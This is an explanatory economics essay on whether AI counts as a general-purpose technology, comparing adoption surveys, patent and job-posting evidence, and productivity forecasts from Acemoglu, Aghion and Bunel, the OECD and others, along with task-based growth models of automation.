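### Wide use

Survey results depend heavily on who answers and what the question covers. The US Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes, while the consultancy McKinsey hears mainly from large corporations. Alexander Bick and two other economists surveyed American workers aged 18 to 64.

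| Survey | Year | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 2017 | using or testing machine learning | 2.8% of firms |
| McKinsey | 2024 | AI in at least one business function | 72% of firms |
| McKinsey | 2024 | generative AI | about two thirds of firms |
| Bick and colleagues | 2024 | generative AI | nearly 40% of workers |
| Census Bureau | 2025 | AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | about 9% of firms |

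Baily and colleagues explain why the Census Bureau's 9 per cent and McKinsey's 72 per cent can both be right. Large firms use AI more, and 14.9 per cent of those with 250 or more employees reported using it to the Census Bureau. McKinsey also counts support functions such as marketing and sales, where AI is most common, while the Census Bureau asked only about producing goods or services. Managers may also not know which tools their staff use.

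The Census Bureau defined AI broadly, giving machine learning and voice recognition as examples, so a firm could answer yes whether it had an old speech-recognition system or had just bought a chatbot. The 9 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about generative AI in particular.

Adoption has risen since. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026, put the share of American firms using AI at 22 per cent, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. These figures come from the same Census question, so they can be compared with each other. Comparing them with the 9 per cent is less safe, because small changes in a question's wording can change the results a great deal.

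The 22 per cent figure is also hard to compare with the spread of electricity, which historians measure by the share of factory machinery that electric motors drove. A firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee uses it for one task, so the share of work done with AI could be far smaller.

Studies of task exposure estimate how much work AI could affect, whether or not anyone uses it yet. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made such an estimate for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). (The second "GPTs" means general-purpose technologies.) Human raters and a language model judged whether such a program could halve the time needed for each task in a government database of occupations without loss of quality. In about 1.8 per cent of jobs, a language model with a simple interface could do this for more than half the tasks. Counting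 software that other firms had built or were likely to build around the models raised the share to just over 46 per cent.

Most of the exposure therefore comes from the added software. If that software counts as part of AI, AI could deeply affect nearly half of all jobs, while the language model alone could deeply affect very few. The ratings also measure only potential, and the people who made them had to guess what future software would do.

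Data on actual use show a narrower pattern. Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its AI system, Claude, to about 3,500 tasks in the same database, and Baily and colleagues compared the results with employment. Computing and mathematical occupations made up 3.4 per cent of employment but 37.2 per cent of conversations, and scientists' share of conversations was seven times their share of employment. Occupations with 87.6 per cent of employment accounted for only 31.8 per cent of conversations. Claude's users may not be typical, and Anthropic assigned conversations to tasks, not to users' actual jobs, but the concentration is too strong to be only an artefact of these limitations.

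Large companies are making deeper use of AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

### Continued improvement

Baily and colleagues use a stricter test of improvement than AI developers usually do. To pass it, developers must get more from the same data, computing power and money. A model that scores higher because its developer spent ten times as much on training has not become more productive in the economist's sense.

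Progress was also fast by this test. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, which over two years would reduce a $100 million training run to $12.5 million. Hardware also improved. A graphics card bought in 2007 cost $1,163 for each trillion calculations per second, and one bought in 2024 cost $20, a fall of 24 per cent a year. Both were consumer cards. The most advanced chips have become much more expensive, though they also do far more.

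Scores on tests of ability have risen even faster in 2026, though they don't hold costs constant. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People can solve all of its interactive puzzles, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9 per cent that day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

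The 37-point difference came from the surrounding software, as did most of the job exposure in Eloundou's study. A historian who counts only the trained model as AI would record a smaller improvement than one who also counts the software that organises its work. Steam engines posed the same problem when better valves and better boilers both saved coal, but everybody agreed that valves and boilers were parts of an engine.

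AI easily meets the criterion on any of these counts. But the criterion doesn't separate AI from computing, because part of AI's improvement came from chips that also run video games.

### Complementary inventions

Firms have built many products on generative AI. Baily and colleagues list writing and programming assistants, agents that can book a flight and rebook it when the price changes, and a tool that helps control-room staff balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Some product designers now set up a system that generates many valid designs instead of drawing a few by hand. For robots, developers have built models that turn images and sensor readings into instructions for moving a joint.

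Some of the examples belong to an earlier kind of AI. JP Morgan Chase reported in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, that its contract-reading software saved 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers. Job postings that mention AI skills rose from at most 2 per cent of the total to about 4 per cent, but most of that rise began around 2017, and Baily and colleagues attribute it to earlier forms of AI. These examples are evidence that AI as a whole has been prompting inventions for a decade, but there is less evidence for generative AI alone, and it covers a shorter period.

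Evidence from programming suggests that faster work does not automatically produce more inventions. An early trial found that programmers with an AI assistant finished a task almost 56 per cent faster. A later study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third criterion concerns new things that people find useful, so releases and downloads are a closer measure of it than lines of code.

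Patents offer a more systematic measure. AI patents issued in the United States began to climb in 2018 and have stayed about 50 per cent above their earlier level since 2019. Baily and colleagues link this to the 2017 publication of the transformer, the design behind most generative AI, but the timing makes that doubtful. A patent takes about three years on average from application to grant, so inventors filed most of the patents issued in 2018 and 2019 before the transformer existed. The rise shows growing invention in machine learning, and generative AI may later have helped keep the level high.

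Patents have other weaknesses as a test. They record invention but not adoption, and tests based on later citations need about a decade of hindsight. AI patents are also hard to identify because they are scattered over many patent classes, whereas economists who tested electricity or gene splicing could start from particular patents or classes. The US patent office identifies AI patents with a machine-learning program, so which patents count as AI depends on the program's probability threshold.

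### The cluster that passes in job postings

*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses job advertisements to get an earlier signal than patents can give. If firms intend to use a technology, they should start hiring people who know it before any patent appears. The paper searches 202 million American postings from January 2010 to October 2019, collected by the company Burning Glass, for 21 technologies that had appeared on a well-known annual list of fashionable ones, including 3D printing, blockchain and robotics.

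Their four measures follow the three criteria:

- For wide use, they calculated how evenly a technology's postings were spread across industries, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every industry has the same share and close to 1 if a single industry has nearly all of it.
- For continued improvement, they took the number of research jobs that mentioned the technology, and also research jobs as a share of all its postings.
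- For complementary inventions, they calculated a second Gini coefficient, for research jobs only. A low figure means that many industries are doing research with the technology.

Machine learning came near the top on all four measures in 2019. It had the most research job postings, and they were spread more evenly across industries than those of any other technology. More than 10 per cent of its postings were for research, a higher share than for cloud computing, robotics or telecommunications. 3D printing, nanotechnology and blockchain looked unlikely to qualify as general-purpose technologies in their current form.

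However, Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that machine learning could not sensibly be tested separately from data science, big data, data mining, business intelligence and natural language processing, because job advertisements tended to ask for them together. In 2019, 54 per cent of postings for natural language processing also mentioned machine learning, as did 36 per cent of those for data science. The researchers found the cluster as a whole relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology, but they could not tell whether the overlap came from different names for the same thing, a newer method replacing an older one, or technologies that work better together.

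Business intelligence means analysing a company's own data, often with charts and reports, and firms did it long before machine learning became popular. Anyone who cites the job-posting study to show that "AI" is a general-purpose technology is therefore using a category that includes much ordinary data analysis. The category excludes robotics, because postings for robotics and machine learning had little overlap.

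The result is also only a ranking, because no known score separates general-purpose technologies from the rest. The study could therefore find machine learning more likely to qualify than blockchain without showing that either does. The closest benchmark was telecommunications, which other researchers had already classed as general-purpose, but it was a more mature technology.

To check their measures, Goldfarb and colleagues compared them with patent counts for the same technologies. The job measures helped to predict patents five years later, even after allowing for earlier patents. But technologies with a high share of research jobs tended to have fewer patents covering fewer fields, and this share is the measure that most clearly sets machine learning apart from cloud computing and robotics. Machine learning's lead in the number and spread of research jobs is better evidence that it is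 a general-purpose technology.

The data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, was the only member of the cluster that did not look general-purpose on its own at that point. Machine learning itself would have failed the test in 2010, when few firms outside a handful of industries used it. Goldfarb and colleagues warn that early-stage technologies, such as quantum computing, may look unpromising for the same reason.

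### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

The three criteria don't account for an invention that is useful almost everywhere but raises productivity only once. Baily and colleagues therefore compare generative AI with three inventions. The light bulb let people see better and work more safely, which raised productivity as workplaces installed it, but the gains stopped once they all had it. The dynamo kept improving and led to one new use after another, which prolonged the gains. The microscope was a new method of invention, which made research itself more productive.

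Trials of generative AI in particular jobs are consistent with a one-time gain in productivity, like the one from the light bulb. In one study, call-centre workers with an AI assistant were 14 per cent more productive, but this gain would not grow unless the assistant or the way people worked kept improving.

Baily and colleagues think generative AI will do more than this because it is still improving and prompting new products. They add in a note that the light bulb's effect was not purely a one-off, because demand for lighting led companies to build central power stations, which later supplied power to motors. Whether that effect was temporary depends on whether we count the light bulb alone or as part of electricity. The same question applies to a chatbot in a call centre.

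They base the case for the dynamo on what they found under the three criteria. They call the case that generative AI is a general-purpose technology compelling, but write that the ultimate test is profitable use on a large scale, and that examples of this were hard to find in 2025. McKinsey's figure, unchanged at 37 per cent, suggests that such examples were not much easier to find a year later.

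For the microscope, Baily and colleagues looked for gains beyond those from earlier machine learning, which had already helped scientists to control the fuel in experimental fusion reactors and predict the properties of new alloys. They found four ways in which generative AI might help:

- It can fill in damaged or missing parts of images, such as a blurred picture of a distant galaxy.
- It can analyse huge collections of text, for instance to trace social prejudices.
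- It can draft literature reviews and grant applications.
- It can simulate patients or materials, so that a project needs fewer laboratories and trials.

Baily and colleagues rate the case that AI aids research as strong, even stronger than the case that it is a general-purpose technology, but their evidence is indirect. After 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors, which doesn't show that they used AI in research. Scientists use Claude heavily, yet the tasks most closely related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9 per cent of conversations. Early drafts of the paper also cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of materials. The study author's university has since questioned whether the work was genuine, and Baily and colleagues removed it.

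Research agents are a more direct test, because they attempt a whole project. The developers of The AI Scientist claimed in 2024 that it could write a publishable paper for as little as $15. Independent reviewers found that five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and that it classed well-known ideas as new. By 2026, agents' coding had improved much more than their judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

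AI has done better in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, but OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors. A method of invention that works where results are easy to check might speed up mathematics and software for years but do much less for medicine, which still requires clinical trials. Such unevenness wouldn't disqualify AI, since the microscope was also more useful in some sciences than in others, but it would limit AI's effect on growth.

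### AI as a large technical system

Some researchers think that asking whether AI is a single general-purpose technology starts from the wrong unit. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is a large technical system, a wide network of equipment, firms and institutions that work together, like a railway network. Its parts are algorithms, computing power, data, and what they call domain structure, meaning the problem an AI system faces and the actions it can take. Each of the first three comes from its own industry, with its own rules and pace of change. Chip-making has a few giant firms, for example, while the data market is opaque and the law governing it is unsettled.

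They then apply the criteria, beginning with wide use, where they found that AI had many applications but little depth. In 2019, even in the information industry, only 2.4 per cent of American job postings were for AI, and in half of the industries the share was below 0.5 per cent. On improvement, they argue that AI advances only when several of its parts advance together. A better algorithm may need a different chip, so progress comes in bursts. On complementary inventions, they dispute the view that one supplying industry prompts invention among its many users. Car makers want low-power chips and accurate algorithms, while hospitals want algorithms whose decisions can be explained, so users push different parts of the system in different directions. They also apply a test from Bekar and colleagues, that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, and say AI fails it because firms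 could go back to older software or to people.

Parts of this description are out of date. Vannuccini and Prytkova wrote that AI programs, with rare exceptions, could do only the single task they were built for, but one model now drafts letters, writes code and interprets images. They wrote that AI mostly replaced older software and not workers, but programmers have since handed whole tasks to AI, and these made up more than half of their requests in the Claude data. They also thought a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, was plausible, but none has come. Their adoption figures are from 2017 to 2019 and no longer describe current use.

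The description of AI as a system has held up better. Since 2021, engineers have redesigned chips around the matrix calculations that AI needs and changed the models to use fewer calculations, which is the joint progress that Vannuccini and Prytkova said was necessary. In 2021 Vannuccini and Prytkova also identified chips and data as "reverse salients", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for parts of a system that lag and hold the rest back. Electricity is now one too. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 that Baily and colleagues cite range from 6.7 to 12 per cent.

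A large technical system can still be a general-purpose technology, though. Hughes developed his theory by studying electric power networks. Vannuccini and Prytkova list energy supply among the recognised large technical systems, and elsewhere in the same paper accept that wide use supports calling electrification general-purpose. Electricity also had lagging parts and many users with different needs: lighting companies wanted evening supply, factories wanted daytime power and chemical plants wanted heat. If electricity can be both a system and a general-purpose technology, so can AI. The objection has more force against Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, whose model has a single supplying sector, than against Bekar and colleagues, who expect a general-purpose technology to develop within a cluster.

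Vannuccini and Prytkova regard AI as the high end of a wider set of automating technologies, most of which work without it. A robot, for example, may use AI or simply repeat a programmed movement. This fits the job postings, in which robotics and machine learning had little connection, although models that control robots are now bringing the two closer. If they are right, showing that AI meets every criterion would not settle whether the automation of all work would be one technology, because some of the machinery involved would lie outside AI.

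### A continuation of computing or a new technology

Researchers who accept that AI is a general-purpose technology disagree about whether it is a new one. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, one aspect of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all.

The case for treating AI as a continuation of earlier information technology rests partly on who has benefited. Bresnahan argued in 2020 that only information technology companies had gained much productivity from AI. Google, Facebook and Amazon already had the data and could quickly change their processes to use AI's predictions. Online shops with recommendation software replaced ordinary shops, continuing a change already under way with computers and the internet. AI also uses largely the same kind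 of capital as earlier information technology, and national accounts record it under the same headings.

Baily and colleagues allow that generative AI may be no more important than earlier advances in computing, whose effects already show up in past growth. If the gains from those advances are fading, generative AI will have to replace them before it can raise growth above its recent rate. On that reading, AI extends the computer era, as cheaper chips and the internet did before it.

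The economic historian Niall Kishtainy takes the other side in the IMF magazine article that groups AI with steam, electricity and computing. He thinks AI is probably distinct and a new method of invention. He expects its effects to take time, though perhaps less than those of earlier technologies, because computing raised productivity much faster than steam had. He accepts that AI's contribution so far is modest. His article is a short survey and doesn't test whether AI is distinct.

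One reason to count AI separately from computing is the service it provides. Agrawal and colleagues argue that computers lowered the cost of arithmetic, the internet lowered the cost of communication, and AI lowers the cost of prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or what a patient's scan shows. By function, then, AI is as distinct from computing as the internet is. AI's reliance on arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because the internet also relies on computers, and Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar still list it separately.

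Counting technologies by knowledge gives a similar answer for a different reason. A programmer who writes payroll software sets out the rules in advance. Someone who trains a neural network supplies examples and lets the program adjust itself, and often can't say afterwards what rules it follows. The two kinds of work take different skills, although both need chips, operating systems and data storage. The distinction is again less clear in the job postings, since employers in 2019 wanted machine learning together with older kinds of data analysis.

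Whether AI is a late stage of computing or a separate technology affects when to expect productivity gains. The main elements of modern computing were in place by the end of the 1940s, and the productivity surge that economists credit to it came about fifty years later. If AI is a late stage of computing, that wait is over, and further gains could arrive as quickly as firms can install new software. If it is a separate technology that began with the transformer in 2017, and it spread as slowly as computing did, the surge would come in the late 2060s. Kishtainy's comparison with steam suggests a shorter wait. Generative AI also reached two fifths of American workers within two years of ChatGPT's release, but early users are not always the ones who discover how to reorganise work around a tool.

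## Productivity forecasts for AI and what each counts as AI

Economists can forecast AI's effect on productivity without deciding whether AI is a new technology or a late stage of computing. Most of them estimate which tasks AI could take over or speed up and how much money this would save, then calculate the effect on the whole economy. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting". The forecasts they cite for the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Forecasters still have to decide what counts as AI, but they do so implicitly when they estimate the share of tasks that AI can affect.

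### Hulten's theorem

The method uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 per cent of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10 per cent. The economy can then do the same bookkeeping with a tenth fewer resources, and the freed workers and machines can produce something else. TFP rises by 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 per cent. Hulten showed that this simple product is enough if the change is small and firms already produce efficiently. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of it to AI:

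TFP gain = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Fogel's social saving for railways was much the same calculation, except that he used the quantity of freight railways carried once they existed. A forecaster has to use a task's share of GDP before AI arrives, so the forecast will be too low if the task becomes cheap and people buy much more of it. Like social saving, the rule leaves out capital deepening, so forecasts of GDP or labour productivity are higher than forecasts of TFP for the same AI.

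### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated his estimate in 2024. It has four inputs:

- Tasks exposed to AI produce 19.9 per cent of GDP. This comes from the study of language models by Eloundou and colleagues.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 per cent of these tasks within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues had calculated this share for computer vision, meaning programs that interpret images, at the costs of the time.
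- AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs where firms use it, the average from a trial with writing tasks and one in customer service.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value that exposed tasks produce.

The first two inputs give the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, and the other two give the saving on each:

0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP is 0.66 per cent higher after ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. The gain in GDP is larger, at 1 to 1.5 per cent, because firms also invest more.

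Acemoglu's forecast combines figures for three kinds of AI. The exposure figure covers language models, the profitability figure covers image recognition, and the savings figure covers chatbots that help office workers. He had little choice, since nobody had measured all three quantities for one technology. But his forecast doesn't describe any particular kind of AI, and it leaves out robots almost entirely.

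Acemoglu wrote in Fortune (2024) that his estimate would be too low if generative AI came to do far more than 4.6 per cent of tasks, or if it transformed science and led to new materials and products. He thought neither was likely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55 per cent over the decade. Acemoglu told him that most studies of AI's productivity effects cover easy, well-defined tasks, and that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence.

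In a later essay Acemoglu kept the forecast but called it "no more than a guesstimate", as Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports. According to Inc. Russia, he now explains it by estimating that simple office and cognitive tasks make up about 20 per cent of American work. He expects firms to automate a quarter of that in ten years, judging by how slowly electricity and computers spread. The quarter is nearly the same as the original 23 per cent, but that figure was based on which uses of image recognition would pay, while the new one is based on how fast firms adopt a technology. Acemoglu concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but he thinks the forecast is holding up because few applications are easy for firms to install.

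The statistics can't yet show whether he is right, because an effect of 0.07 points a year would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effect on aggregate productivity small so far and attribute the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. The economist Alex Imas disagrees. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, that he saw signs of AI in the aggregate figures. Syverson (2026) finds convincing gains in a few case studies but no certainty about the economy as a whole. A small effect now would also be consistent with much larger forecasts, since steam and electricity added little to productivity in their early years.

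### Forecasts with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and got a result ten times as large:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 0.68 percentage points a year

Aghion and Bunel took their 60 per cent exposure figure from a study based on the abilities a job needs rather than the tasks it contains. They raised the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate from 23 to 50 per cent because computing costs had been falling by about 22 per cent a year, which would make more uses worthwhile during the decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 per cent. Their estimate of cost savings included an early trial of programmers using an AI assistant, which Acemoglu had left out because he considered the task too narrow. Their forecasts range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of added productivity growth a year,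 depending on whether every input takes its lowest or highest value.

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast that doesn't divide work into tasks. Labour productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher in 1921–32 than in 1899–1913, and American growth was 0.8 points higher in 1996–2007 than in 1984–95. If AI raises growth as much as electricity or computing did, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This forecast treats AI as one general-purpose technology and attributes all of each past acceleration to another, electricity in Europe and computing in America, so it attributes none to the assembly line.

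The analogy with electricity also depends on when AI began. Aghion and Bunel estimate that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. They date AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect gains in the next few years. The same lag would put the gains in the late 2040s if AI began with the transformer in 2017. If it began with the first AI programs in the 1950s, the gains should have come in the 1980s, but they did not.

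The OECD's estimates fall between Acemoglu's and the highest from Aghion and Bunel. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, combines gains in particular tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and likely adoption of it. In its model, industries buy from one another, so cheaper legal work, for instance, also lowers costs in banking. It forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. A later version gives 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract, which the Japanese blogger himaginary reproduces in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, puts the gain at 0.3 to 0.7 points in the United States and up to 50% lower in the other G7 economies.

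Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* covers only generative AI, yet it estimates that AI could affect 40 per cent of labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's share. Cunningham's (2025) compilation, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists the Penn Wharton result as 0.15 percentage points a year and a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast for the United States as just under 1.5 points a year. The Goldman Sachs forecast covers the ten years "following widespread business adoption", whenever that happens, so it doesn't conflict with a low figure for the next ten years.

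The newest forecast comes from economists working with Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model AI as the automation of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030 and offer three scenarios without choosing between them. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030. The economists surveyed American adults, and the median answers matched the middle scenario.

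Jonathan Haskel bases his forecast on investment in software, research, data and similar assets rather than on tasks. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, the abstract of a talk he gave in 2026, describes this approach. It is much like the one Oliner and Sichel used to account for computing.

The table compares these forecasts. Korinek and colleagues publish only totals, so their yearly rates come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

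| Forecast | What counts as AI | Tasks | Period | Added growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | language models, with adoption based on image recognition | 20% exposed, 4.6% affected | 10 years | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | generative AI | 40% of labour income exposed | to 2035 | 0.15 (productivity) |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | AI in exposed activities, by industry | varies by industry | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) |
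| Aghion and Bunel, tasks | AI in general, except in research | 60% exposed, 30% affected | 10 years | 0.68 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel, analogy | one technology like electricity or computing | not counted | 10 years | 0.8–1.3 (labour productivity) |
| Haskel | software, research, data and related investment | not counted | long run | up to 1.0 in the US, 0.3 in Europe (labour productivity) |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | automation of cognitive work | 4% affected | 6 years | 0.12 (TFP) |
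| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | same | 12% affected | 6 years | 0.51 (TFP) |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | same | 30% affected | 6 years | 2.10 (TFP) |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. Its inputs are nearly the same, and so is the total gain, 0.7 per cent. Its yearly rate is higher mostly because the gain is spread over six years instead of ten.

### How much of the gap comes from the boundary

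The formula multiplies its inputs, so anyone can replace one forecaster's inputs with another's. The middle rows below change Acemoglu's inputs a few at a time.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Share adopted | Saving per task | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, with Aghion and Bunel's exposure | 60% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.20 |
| Acemoglu, with Aghion and Bunel's adoption and savings | 20% | 50% | 22.8% | 0.23 |
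| Acemoglu, with every task in the economy exposed | 100% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.33 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 22.8% | 0.68 |

Assuming that AI can affect more tasks multiplies Acemoglu's result by three, and assuming higher adoption and savings multiplies it by about 3.4, so each accounts for roughly half of the gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Even if AI could affect every task in the economy, Acemoglu's assumptions about adoption and savings would give only half of their figure.

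Differences in what counts as AI probably explain less than half of the gap between the forecasts, because part of the difference in exposure comes from how researchers measure it. Penn Wharton's economists estimated twice as much exposure to generative AI as Acemoglu did for his category, which is at least as wide. Korinek and colleagues use the same definition of AI in all their scenarios, and the 20-fold increase in the TFP gain from modest to extreme comes in roughly equal parts from capability, adoption and savings.

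Acemoglu expects manufacturing and construction to take longer to automate because robots are still limited. If AI-guided robots could do physical tasks worth another 20 per cent of GDP, and his other inputs stayed the same, his forecast would roughly double, from 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points a year. If firms found robots worth buying for only a tenth of those tasks, it would rise to about 0.10. Both increases are also small compared with the difference between 0.07 and 0.68.

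Research is the other obvious addition, and Aghion and Bunel leave it out too. Suppose that research produces TFP growth of 1 per cent a year, that AI could help with all research tasks, and that Aghion and Bunel's adoption and savings apply. After ten years the same research budget would produce about 11 per cent more, which would add 0.11 percentage points to yearly growth. Adoption takes time, so the average addition over the decade would be about half that, which would nearly double Acemoglu's forecast but raise Aghion and Bunel's by less than a tenth. The gain from research would continue after the decade ended, so a ten-year forecast leaves out most of what a wider category would add.

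Nobody knows whether 23 or 50 per cent is the better figure for adoption. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites Gallup figures showing that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. Neither of these Gallup figures measures the share of tasks.

### What the rule leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on a forum for the effective altruism movement, objects that Acemoglu claimed to estimate AI's whole effect but excluded its most important channels. The objection is fair as a criticism of the rule, which covers only savings on things people already do. A task that doesn't exist yet has no share of GDP, so the formula gives it no weight however valuable it becomes. But Acemoglu himself told Lichtenberg that new tasks, one of the excluded channels, are the real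 way for AI to complement workers, and he gave podcasts as an example of something new that greatly expanded the demand for news.

The rule also leaves out gains from reorganising work. Suppose a forecaster in 1910 had applied it to electric motors in factories where power made up, say, 5 per cent of costs. Even free power would have raised productivity by only about 5 per cent. Crafts used an estimate that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the 1920s, or about 27 per cent over the decade. Even if part of that gain belongs to the assembly line, the forecaster could have learned little about the rest from the price of power. A firm that reorganises its work around AI might gain in the same way.

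Hulten's theorem also assumes that firms already produce as much as is worthwhile. The American workshops that Hornbeck and Rotemberg studied produced less than that, so railways raised output by more than the saving on freight. AI could have the same effect on firms that are too small. Aghion and Bunel worry instead that the few large companies that control data and computing power could keep new firms out.

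The rule is also only a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats each task's share of GDP as fixed while the task's cost changes. What happens to the share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can use more of a cheap task in place of others. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post on these forecasts, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings and court dates. There the elasticity is low, and the slow tasks limit the gain. For a group of tasks that starts at 20 per cent of GDP and becomes *x* times as productive, with elasticity σ:

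productivity relative to before = (0.8 + 0.2 × *x*^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *x*^0.2.

| Method | Tasks become 10% more productive | Tasks become 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Share × cost saving | 1.8% | 18% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.9% | 34% |
| Elasticity 1 | 1.9% | 58% |
| Elasticity 2 | 2.0% | 180% |

The methods agree for a small improvement, where the elasticity hardly matters, but for a tenfold improvement the elasticity matters more than anything else in the calculation. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain can never exceed 56 per cent, even if the improved tasks become free, because people still have to do everything else.

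Korinek and colleagues' scenarios give an idea of when multiplying the inputs becomes too inaccurate. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 per cent of all tasks and more than doubles productivity in them. Multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4 per cent, while the full model gives 13.4, so the shortcut is good enough for every task-based forecast in the table. It would fail if AI made most work many times cheaper, because the result would then depend on the few tasks that stayed expensive. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect lags and other economic forces to keep growth to perhaps 4 or 5 per cent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, which is still about twice the American rate in 2025.

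## Full automation of work as one change or a sequence of changes

Forecasters who multiply a task's share of GDP by the cost saving on it assume that AI will take over a modest part of the work. To study full automation, economists use growth models that cover all tasks, with machines doing a growing share of them. In most of these models, the power loom, the steam engine, the computer and AI are steps in one long process, but the final step would have effects unlike those of any earlier one.

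### Growth as the automation of tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described an economy that produces its output by completing a list of tasks. Workers do them all at first. Machines take tasks over as inventors find ways to build them and as wages rise enough to make them worth buying. With ten equally important tasks, the production function is:

*Y* = *A* × (*X*₁ × *X*₂ × … × *X*₁₀)^(1/10)

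Each *X* is the amount of one task that the economy performs. If machines do three tasks and people do seven, with capital and labour each spread evenly over their tasks, the formula becomes, apart from a constant, *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7. This is the production function used in growth accounting. Once machines do a fourth task, the exponent on capital rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

That exponent is also capital's share of national income, so Zeira's model implies that two centuries of automation should have steadily raised that share. But Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe labour's share of output in industrial countries as approximately constant over that time, which means capital's share was too.

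In 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed the stability of labour's share of income to the creation of new tasks. Farm machinery took work from farm labourers, but people later found new kinds of jobs, such as radiographer and software tester. Labour's share stays stable if new tasks for people appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

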